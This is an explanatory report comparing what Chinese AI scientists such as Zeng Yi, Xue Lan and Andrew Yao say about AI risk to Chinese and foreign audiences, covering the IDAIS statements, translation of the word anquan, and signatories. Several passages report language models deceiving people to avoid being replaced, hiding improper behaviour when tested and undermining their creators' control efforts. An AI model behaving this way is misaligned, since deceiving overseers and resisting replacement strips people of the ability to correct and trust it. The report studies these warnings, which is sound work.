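# What Chinese AI scientists say about AI risk at home and abroad

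## The scientists, the Chinese media and the word anquan

Since 2023 a small group of senior Chinese figures in artificial intelligence (AI) has joined foreign colleagues in warning that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Many of these warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft and sign a joint statement. The same people also lecture, write and give interviews in Chinese. Foreign observers often assume that their statements in Chinese are milder and focus more on economic development and "security" than on catastrophe.

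Two statements from the first half of 2024 help explain that impression. In March, participants at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. In June, Zhang Ya-Qin (2024), one of the four founders of IDAIS, opened *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI") by describing AI as the greatest force for technological change of the present age and the engine of a fourth industrial revolution.

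His sentence does not contradict the signed one, since an engine can be both powerful and dangerous. But the two would give readers very different ideas of what worries China's scientists. If such differences appear throughout the record, the cause could be censorship, the speakers' sense of their audiences, or real differences of view. American policy arguments already rely on assumptions about how China discusses the risks. Thomas Mahnken, of the Washington defence think tank CSBA, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel conversation about them. The newsletter Logogram quotes the remark in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*. Mahnken's own worry was that the United States would move too slowly.

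### The people

Five of the nine people who matter most here hold posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese) is dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 after decades in the United States. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhang Bo helped set up the university's first AI group in 1978 and is dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection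 for AI systems. Logogram points out that this gives him some incentive to stress the dangers.

The other two at Tsinghua, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, are not computer scientists. Xue is a public policy scholar and dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and her statements should be read as a diplomat's.

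Three more lead institutions that depend on state backing. Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhou Bowen, who spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and later ran AI at the retailer JD.com, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zheng Nanning, the ninth, is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. He has the smallest public record on this subject, though the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Why does AI matter for all of humanity* (2025) pictures him among the experts at that year's World AI Conference, a large annual gathering in Shanghai.

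None of the nine is a dissident or an outsider. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, working in universities whose presidents are generally party officials. So these speakers have positions to lose. They also have an audience in government that a foreign petition-signer would want, and some reason to keep it.

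### Where they speak, and who edits them

Chinese outlets differ in how many people handle a scientist's words before they reach the public. Control is tightest at the three central outlets: People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Xinhua, the state news agency; and China Central Television (CCTV), the national broadcaster. All three work under the guidance of the party's central propaganda department. CCTV reaches most households, and newspapers across the country reprint Xinhua's copy. People's Daily has fewer casual readers, but officials study it for signs of what the leadership will tolerate.

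A scientist interviewed for such a paper does not choose how the subject is framed. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching artificial superintelligence"), on page 7 of People's Daily, Zeng Yi answers questions from Peng Fei, one of the paper's own commentators (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Xue Lan's July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated into English by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), included a question about what the party's foresight on AI owes to its philosophy of governance. Xue answered it respectfully. Earlier in the interview he had called loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, the most concerning kind of risk. These papers also cover more everyday worries. *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?"; Wang, 2026), in the overseas edition of People's Daily, discusses students who hand their thinking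 over to AI. Chinese newspapers name a responsible editor on each page, and Wang was the editor named on that one.

Local party bodies supervise the city and financial papers, whose editors have somewhat more freedom and whose readers are mostly urban and professional. Wenhui Bao belongs to a press group under Shanghai's party committee, and the financial outlet Yicai belongs to the city's state-owned broadcaster. Shen (2023) interviewed Zeng for Wenhui Bao in May about an open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI models for six months. Zeng, who had signed the letter, defended the pause, said that six months would not be enough, and suggested that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. The page lists two responsible editors.

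Private companies or individuals own and edit commercial technology media and public accounts on WeChat, the messaging service that nearly every Chinese adult uses. Regulators can order a post taken down, and the platform can delete it without an order. A post may reach a few hundred people or several million. Many accounts shorten and retitle speeches they reprint from elsewhere, so they are useful for seeing what circulates but unreliable for exact wording.

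Scientists have the most control over their words in a lecture or journal article, but the audience is small. In 2021, Huang and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, in a journal. Lectures need more care as evidence of what scientists say at home, because the audience in Beijing is not necessarily Chinese. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) ("Seminar on AI development and governance") records a panel at the state guesthouse in March 2024, hosted by a research centre under the State Council. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke alongside the global chairman of PwC, an Australian mining executive and an adviser from an American think tank. Logogram, by contrast, found many speeches on AI risk that Chinese scientists had given to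 exclusively Chinese audiences and that had not been promoted in English.

In a dialogue with the People's Daily, Zeng named the failure to align superintelligence with human values, and the loss of control over it, as the core risk. This is stronger language than one might expect where the media is most tightly controlled.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish "safety", which concerns accidents and unintended behavior by AI systems, from "security", which concerns attackers, theft and threats to the state. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). It appears in the Chinese term for "national security" and in the Chinese name of IDAIS, 人工智能安全国际对话. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) uses that name in reporting on the series' London meeting. The meeting was about cyberattacks and biological misuse, which an English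 speaker might well call security matters, but the Chinese name covers them too.

Translators therefore have to choose, and their choice can change what a scientist seems to have said. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Andrew Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than people had imagined, which made the *anquanxing* (安全性) of AI even more important. Song (2025), in *全球专家论道AI* ("Global experts discuss AI"), gives the Chinese wording. The financial newswire behind GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025) translated the word as "the security of AI" and had him call for "security governance". Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, used "AI safety" and "safety governance" for what are plainly the same remarks. "Safety" is the better translation because Yao's reasons had nothing to do with hackers. He said that AI, unlike traditional algorithms,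 comes with no theoretical guarantees, and that experts fear people may struggle to control systems smarter than themselves. A reader who had only the newswire could compare it with the IDAIS statement that came out of Shanghai that same week and conclude that Yao had signed a statement about safety but spoken about security, when the difference came from the translation.

The second example works the other way. Towards the end of his People's Daily dialogue Zeng credited China with emphasising 统筹发展和安全, literally "coordinating development and *anquan*". In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the state's English-language newspaper rendered this as "the coordination of development and safety". In an interview about superintelligence that sounds like a commitment to keep AI under control. To a Chinese reader it is a stock phrase of government whose *anquan* takes in the security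 of the state, and the English hides the difference. (Elsewhere in the same excerpts, privacy leaks and disinformation became "security issues", so an English reader meets two subjects where a Chinese reader meets one.)

The development-and-security formula calls for pursuing development and *anquan* together. It is far older than AI policy and applies well beyond it, and officials use variants of it wherever they discuss AI. Premier Li Qiang used the idea at the 2025 conference when he said that AI development must be weighed against security risks, as Dawn reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Singer and colleagues find it in the final version of China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which placed equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, which they write as "safety/security". The evaluations this regulation requires mostly check that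 a model will not produce politically sensitive content, which is also a matter of *anquan* but is far from what the IDAIS signatories had in mind.

Official English also varies between "security" and "safety." MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American research institute, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on "development, security, and governance" in 2023 and on a "safety governance framework" in 2025. Someone reading only the English might infer a change of policy, but the difference could come from a change of translator. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao Xu, 2025), a Fudan University researcher's article for the magazine Beijing Review, has "security" in its title, while the university's Chinese summary uses *anquan* in a phrase about giving it and development equal weight.

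The subject now has the highest political standing. Xi gave the keynote at the 2026 conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A scientist who repeats the formula is therefore using standard public language, and the formula alone is weak evidence of what he or she believes. But Zeng immediately follows it by saying that it would be better to slow down a little than to lead human society into a danger from which it cannot return.

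Sometimes the context does not settle the translation either. Zhou Bowen told the 2025 conference that development and *anquan* were equally important and called for research on "endogenous" *anquan*. Song explained the term to readers as protection built into an information system, like the body's immune system, rather than an external firewall. The comparison comes from computer security, which supports translating *anquan* as "security", but Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best-known work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so "safety" would also be defensible.

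### What counts as a gap

Even when the translation is right, people use "gap" for three different findings. The most serious would be a contradiction, where someone affirms to one audience what they deny to another. The IDAIS statement of March 2024 asks AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Two weeks later, Zhang Ya-Qin told the Beijing forum that developers should put 10 percent of their funds into studying risk and that the risk from AI models was still manageable, according to the financial outlet Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. The two figures differ, but the IDAIS text is a jointly drafted consensus statement, so no participant chose every figure in it, and a share of research budgets is not the same as a share of a developer's funds. Zhang also said that the risk would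 grow rapidly once AI extended into physical and biological systems. This looks like a softer version of the IDAIS position rather than a denial of it.

A change of emphasis is easier to find but proves less. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then explained his position to Chinese readers in *AI会灭绝人类* ("Will AI wipe out humanity?"), a set of short pieces by Zeng, Chen and Li on the Global Times website. His piece is headed with the claim that near-term risks are more urgent than distant ones. In it he assured readers that the signatories did not want to hold back AI's development, but he also wrote that developers have a duty to ensure that AI poses no risk to human survival. He kept the statement's warning and added more reassurance. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), from the International Research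 Center for AI Ethics and Governance, makes much the same case in English, so the reassurance is not only for Chinese readers.

Silence, meaning that a person raises a danger with one audience but not with another, is the hardest of the three to establish, because someone else may have cut the remark. Song's report of Yao's remarks in 2025 goes straight from the importance of *anquan* to sharing the benefits of AI among countries. It omits his point about systems that people might be unable to control, which both English reports of the same remarks include. A reader who saw only Song's report would wrongly conclude that Yao had said nothing about loss of control. Zeng's People's Daily dialogue, by contrast, became milder on some points in English. When China Daily's editors shortened it for English readers, they kept his fear of "catastrophic consequences" but cut the sentence that named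 alignment failure and loss of control as the core risk, as well as his account of language models that deceive people to avoid being replaced.

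## What the scientists sign and say for international audiences

Although the five IDAIS statements are joint texts, they are the most reliable part of the international record. They reach the public as the participants signed them, whereas a newspaper editor can cut a scientist's remark. The first two statements warn of existential risk, while the most recent is mainly about hackers and homemade pathogens.

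### Oxford and Beijing

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, prints the resulting statement in English and Chinese.

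The participants wrote that users could easily get round the safety filters on current systems, and that AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether, and said that even systems that worked as intended could destabilise existing institutions. They concluded that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades."

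The participants called on governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They wanted independent auditors to examine the developers of the most advanced models. They also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Leading developers, they said, should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

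Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed the statement. The press release also quotes the four conveners individually, and the two Chinese conveners, Zhang and Yao, sound milder than the statement they signed. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for the world to work together on the safe progress of AI. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell added that those who could not do so must not build one. A press officer may have picked the quotations, but a change of audience cannot explain the difference in tone between the Chinese and Western scientists, because all four are quoted in the same English document.

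The Oxford text asked for red lines without listing any. Participants at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied five:

- Unless people expressly agree and take part, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
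- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other four lines.

Three of the five rules concern what a system is *able* to do, which is a much harder standard to meet than good behaviour. A developer could not meet it by showing that a model had never copied itself. The IDAIS participants put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. However, the words "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever enforces the rules.

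Enforcement would start with national registration of large models and training runs. An international audit would then determine whether each country's regulations met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. A Chinese scientist risked more by endorsing an outside audit of Chinese regulation, with trade at stake, than by calling for an international institution to govern AI. Calling for an institution carried little risk because China's foreign ministry had already said in October 2023 that it supported discussions on one at the United Nations, as MIRI records.

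### Venice, Shanghai and London

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the group's meeting in Venice that September, no longer uses the word "existential". The participants still warned that loss of human control or malicious use could have catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity, and that such risks "could arrive at any time", but they gave less space to the danger and more to the institutions that might contain it.

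The participants made three proposals. First, national safety authorities would meet through an international body and agree on emergency plans, incident reporting and "tripwires", which are warning signs that oblige someone to act. Second, before deploying a model above a set threshold, developers would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most capable models, governments could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training. Third, global funds would support verification research so that states could check each other's claims about their AI systems. The proposals replaced the earlier demand for a third of research budgets with one for a "significant fraction" of global spending.

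They also asked governments to keep safety research separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities. This matters especially to Chinese signatories, because political tension could end their joint work with Americans regardless of what either side thinks about the risk.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 produced the boldest factual claim in the series. Earlier statements had been about what AI might do later. This time the participants wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples and case studies. The risk they named was deception, which could allow systems to escape human control. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the site of the non-profit FAR.AI, summarises their three demands:

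1. Governments should require safety assurance from developers, with rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release.
2. The international community should set red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
3. Researchers should develop ways of building systems that are safe by design, so that protection is not something engineers add at the end.

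The second demand differs from the Beijing list in the word "verifiable", which brings together the red lines of March 2024 and the verification research of Venice. The Oxford signatories had asked for sufficient human control two years before the Shanghai text, so Jin overstates its novelty when he describes it as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. Its new claim was that the problem had already begun to appear.

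At its London meeting on 17–19 April 2026, the group turned to people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR published the full text from the meeting in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The participants predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said biological misuse was following more slowly, but that the most capable AI systems were already outperforming PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

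The participants mainly asked states to recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it, with a particular responsibility for the United States and China. On cyberattacks, they wanted a legal compact requiring tests before release and a delay for any model that proved dangerous enough, because voluntary promises were not sufficient. On biology, they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, to research ways of removing dangerous biological information from the training data. Many Chinese companies release such models, so this request applied to them as well as to foreign developers.

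In the fourth of the Beijing red lines, participants said in 2024 that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In the 2026 London text, they wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. That is close to saying the line has been crossed, but they were describing systems directed by humans.

The London text, the latest that Yao and Zhang signed for an international audience, is mostly about security. It lists loss of control as one of the "broader set of risks ahead", for which the cyber problem should serve as a warning. This change of subject complicates the usual contrast between scientists' talk of "safety" abroad and "security" at home.

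### Who signed

The table counts only signatures. Attending is easy to confuse with signing because the organisers' press material puts famous participants first and lists the signatories separately. The middle column covers the nine people introduced earlier, and the last column covers others from institutions or companies in China.

| Meeting | Signatories among the nine | Other signatories from China |
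|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Zhang HongJiang (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun | Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying; Zhang Ya-Qin on one of two lists | Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Tang Jie (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua), He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
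| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Xu Wei and He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Wei Kai and Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University), Zhu Yibo (Stepfun), Tian Tian (RealAI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin in its report |

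The first three rows rest mainly on FAR.AI's page, which marks each person's signatures. Its marks for Shanghai are plainly incomplete, since only Fu Ying has one. The fuller Shanghai list comes from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which needs more caution because the page survives in an unofficial copy of the series' website. The copy omits Zhang Ya-Qin from the Venice list, though FAR.AI counts him as a signatory. It also omits the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, whom FAR.AI counts too, so a clerical error is more likely than a refusal by Zhang to sign.

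The Shanghai organisers named Zhou Bowen among the prominent attendees, and his laboratory was one of the hosts. Two of its researchers are listed as signatories, but he is not. The Shanghai statement therefore shouldn't be quoted as his view, though his absence from the list is poor evidence that he rejects it. A year later he was on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. It sets out a research agenda, with a section on assessing the risk of losing control. Directors of state-backed laboratories may find a research agenda easier to endorse than a warning, though nothing Zhou has said in public shows that this was his reason.

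Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun are also missing from the Shanghai list. Zeng had signed all three earlier statements, and he still expressed worry about superintelligence in his later dialogue with People's Daily.

Neither Zhang Bo nor Zheng Nanning appears among the signatories of the first four statements. Tian Tian, the chief executive of Zhang Bo's company RealAI, signed twice. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. This is one of the group's central fears, and it matches the first of the Beijing red lines, which Zheng did not sign. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the conference, also reports that Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on AI in April.

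### Reading the statements in Chinese

Each of the first four statements has an English and a Chinese version on the IDAIS site, and Tsinghua published both versions of the London text on its own news page. The Chinese version of the Oxford statement gives a stronger warning than the English, although the organisers or their Chinese partners could easily have softened it in translation for readers in China. Both versions open the sentence with "we believe", but the English continues that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses 将 (*jiang*), "will": 人工智能将对全人类构成生存性风险.

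The Oxford demands are also firmer in Chinese. In English, developers of the most advanced models *should* show, to regulators' satisfaction, that their systems will not cross red lines. In Chinese, they *must* prove it to get the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. But the English warning that AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" is softer in Chinese, where AI could damage or weaken existing "social mechanisms" (社会机制). That term is vaguer and perhaps less likely to make a Chinese reader think of the state.

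The English and Chinese versions of the London text differ in ways that look more like haste than policy. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has less money, hundreds of billions of dollars, but more lives, tens of millions. Some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" in English and "now hard to avoid" in Chinese. The English footnote defines "non-state actors" as people and groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. Tsinghua AIR labels the English the original and the Chinese an official translation, so the English should prevail in any dispute about what the scientists agreed to.

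Tsinghua's news items about Venice offer another comparison, because the university writes them for its own readers. Tsinghua AIR's English item, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), reports a call to work together on "AI risks". Its Chinese item, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) ("AI safety is a 'global public good', and global cooperation cannot wait"), reports a call to deal with the *catastrophic* risks (灾难性风险) that AI might bring, and the warning that misuse or loss of control could be disastrous for all humanity.

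Only the presentation of the Shanghai statement fits the expected pattern. The IDAIS site shows English readers an excerpt claiming that current systems undermine their creators' control, while the excerpt for Chinese readers is about ensuring alignment and human control for the sake of human well-being. This difference is a choice of excerpt, with a link to the Chinese statement beside it, and is weak evidence compared with the Oxford wording.

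### Open letters and speeches

The international record also includes three open letters. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt, while the extinction statement of May 2023 is a single sentence and proposes no policy. The most drastic, the call of October 2025, seeks a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. No proposal in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London texts goes that far. The closest is the Venice suggestion that independent experts might have to approve a safety case before training continues.

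Zeng signed both of the 2023 letters and explained why in Chinese each time. Other Chinese figures also signed the extinction statement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the participation of high-level members of China's AI community in that statement and in the 2023 British summit was among the steps that led to CnAISDA, the network of institutions that represents China in international work on AI safety.

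Signing one open letter on AI does not imply support for another. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide to the texts, notes that the letters differed in both their ideas and their signatories. Neither signing the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war nor signing an IDAIS statement shows that a scientist supported a ban on superintelligence in 2025. Anyone who attributes that position to a Chinese scientist should first find the name on the October 2025 list.

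A speech is better evidence of a person's own view than a jointly signed text, because the speaker does not have to agree the wording with others. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He told the council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no way to protect themselves from systems that exploit human weaknesses. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons. On 30 April 2026, he and Xue Lan spoke at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill.

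### Foreign audiences on Chinese soil

Two of the five IDAIS meetings took place in China, with Chinese institutions as partners, so it is convenient but inaccurate to describe all these statements as made "abroad". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang Tiejun chairs, co-hosted the 2024 meeting. In 2025 the partners were Zhou's laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

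Both meetings ended with a presentation to Chinese officials. On the second day in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. They discussed existential risk, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. In Shanghai, the scientists presented the text on deception to senior officials and technology executives. These accounts come from the organisers, who had good reason to report a warm welcome, and they don't name any of the officials. But it would have been awkward for the organisers to invent the meetings, because many Chinese participants could have contradicted them.

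In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had referred to IDAIS results and statements when drawing up policies and regulations. He did not say which Chinese rules he meant, and as a founder of the series he is not a neutral judge of its influence. But his remark shows that he regarded the Chinese government as one of the statements' readers, which he would be unlikely to say publicly if the warnings were meant only for foreigners.

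## What five leading signatories tell Chinese audiences

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have each signed at least three of the five IDAIS statements, and all five also speak about AI to Chinese audiences. This makes it possible to compare what each person said to foreign and Chinese audiences at about the same time. The points to compare are whether the speakers name loss of control or extinction, whether they ask for red lines or a slowdown, how much of the talk is about development, and whom they blame for the danger.

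The evidence is better for some of the five than for others. Zeng and Xue each gave People's Daily a long interview in 2026, within four months of an event in Washington where both spoke. Zhang has published several pieces in Chinese under his own name. Yao's remarks come from journalists' reports, mostly in English, and the comparison for Fu rests on accounts in both languages of a single trip to Paris. The evidence does not include television. A search for a CCTV transcript of Yao on these dangers found none, and the broadcasts of the other four remain unchecked. The comparison therefore covers what the five tell readers and conference audiences, which may differ from what most Chinese people have heard.

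### Zeng Yi

Peng and Zeng began their conversation in People's Daily on 9 January 2026 with the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Peng told readers that the statement called for postponing (暂缓) the work, a milder demand than the prohibition its signatories want, and asked why so many prominent people had signed.

Zeng answered that people fear what they cannot know in advance. He described AGI as a tool with broad uses. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive, and people could hardly understand its thoughts, let alone control them. He cited research in which mainstream language models deceived people when they faced replacement, and hid improper behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. These findings are nearly the same as the central claim of the IDAIS statement from Shanghai, which he had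 not signed.

Peng then suggested that every major technological revolution had ended well once the technology matured and governance caught up, and asked why superintelligence should be an exception. Zeng rejected the comparison. He said that no earlier tool could have had a mind of its own, and that the danger would not be limited to employment, privacy or education. A disaster could happen, he explained, if a system's goals differed slightly from human values and its abilities magnified the difference. He said the internet makes this more likely because it contains so much bad human behaviour for a system to learn from. He wanted developers and regulators to stop waiting for problems to appear before acting, and called for 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking"), a party expression for preparing for the worst case.

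His technical advice went well beyond party language. He said safety should be part of a model's "genes", so that nobody can delete it, and developers should not weaken a guardrail because it makes the model somewhat less capable. He thought repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with privacy leaks and false information. He considered alignment harder, and expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, to fail with superintelligence. He hoped for a system that would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself.

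Peng's final question, which was about politics, included the charge that some developed countries were driving towards superintelligence with the accelerator to the floor. That line was Peng's, and Zeng was more careful. He warned against an arms race and said that the world needs an efficient international institution with the power to act. He said that every sovereign state has a duty to prevent blind development in the absence of rules, and that this duty is greatest for developed countries with advanced technology. That puts most of the responsibility on foreign countries, though he named none.

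Zeng then endorsed the development-and-security formula and recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. The formula does not rank development and security, but in his next sentence he put security first, preferring a slower pace to avoid 万劫不复, an idiom for ruin without hope of recovery. Quoting only the formula would make him sound like an official, and quoting only the ending would make him sound like a campaigner. Apart from the formula and a few words about the uses of AGI, he said almost nothing about development.

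Zeng spoke to a foreign audience in a discussion that Senator Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April, which Pekingnology transcribed in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked whether people who gave AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity were exaggerating. Zeng sided with the warnings. He said that he, the American physicist Max Tegmark and Xue Lan all supported the superintelligence statement, which he summarized as "we should stop superintelligence". He said scientists had so far found no practical way to make it safe enough. Sanders asked if he meant that the technology could escape human control with calamitous results, and Zeng said yes.

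He also gave the Americans an argument that he had not offered People's Daily. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that no formal system could settle every mathematical question, as David Hilbert had hoped one would. Zeng took this to suggest that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI system 100 percent safe, so that the realistic aim is to make it as safe as possible before going further. (This is a looser use of those theorems than a logician would accept, since they don't rule out proofs about particular systems.)

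Much of the rest of what Zeng told Sanders matched the January conversation. He said that AI learns its misconduct from human data. His institute, he said, had sorted safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He again said he hoped for a "super altruistic" system, and that he was not against powerful AI.

In Washington, Zeng spoke of stopping superintelligence, but in People's Daily he spoke of slowing down a little. In Washington he also criticised companies for persuading the public that current AI understands what it says, and hoped that nobody would build a "super evil" AI to create a "tech empire". In People's Daily, the warning about reckless development was aimed mainly at developed countries. These are differences of emphasis, but neither Zeng nor Peng told Chinese readers that he himself supported the statement they were discussing. That omission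 matters because a reader of People's Daily would take Zeng for an expert explaining other people's alarm.

The two differ little on the danger itself. He did not use the word "extinction" in his own answers on either occasion, although he had told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried that risk.

Zeng's statements in Chinese have become stronger over time. When Shen interviewed him for Wenhui Bao on 12 May 2023, he argued for the six-month pause mainly on near-term grounds. He said generative AI could produce false information and destroy trust, and people were already handing decisions to tools that could not bear responsibility for them. He blamed the companies, saying that all of them were investing in large models, few talked about preventing harm, and they had begun experimenting "too early and too aggressively". He also said the speed of development could turn potential risks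 into 实存风险 within weeks. Here the term means risks that have become real, as opposed to potential ones, and should not be translated as "existential risks".

Shen asked Zeng whether people could keep AI under control for ever, as a tool. Zeng replied that they had no choice but to do their utmost, through testing, ethical rules and responsible deployment. He did not promote growth or mention extinction, though he signed the statement on extinction less than three weeks later. He complained that AI does very little for the climate or biodiversity because education and health offer clearer economic returns, and he wanted cities to leave people room to live without AI. Elsewhere on the page, Shen quoted Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, who thought that people had dealt with such risks many times before and need not worry too much.

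The city newspaper printed Zeng's milder remarks in 2023, and the party's central newspaper printed his stronger ones in 2026. AI models changed a good deal in between, and the two interviews are too far apart to show what either newspaper would allow. They do count against a simple rule that scientists sound milder in more official outlets. Zeng's subject also varies with the occasion. In November 2025, weeks after the superintelligence statement, he lectured at Peking University on AI governance for sustainable development, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025).

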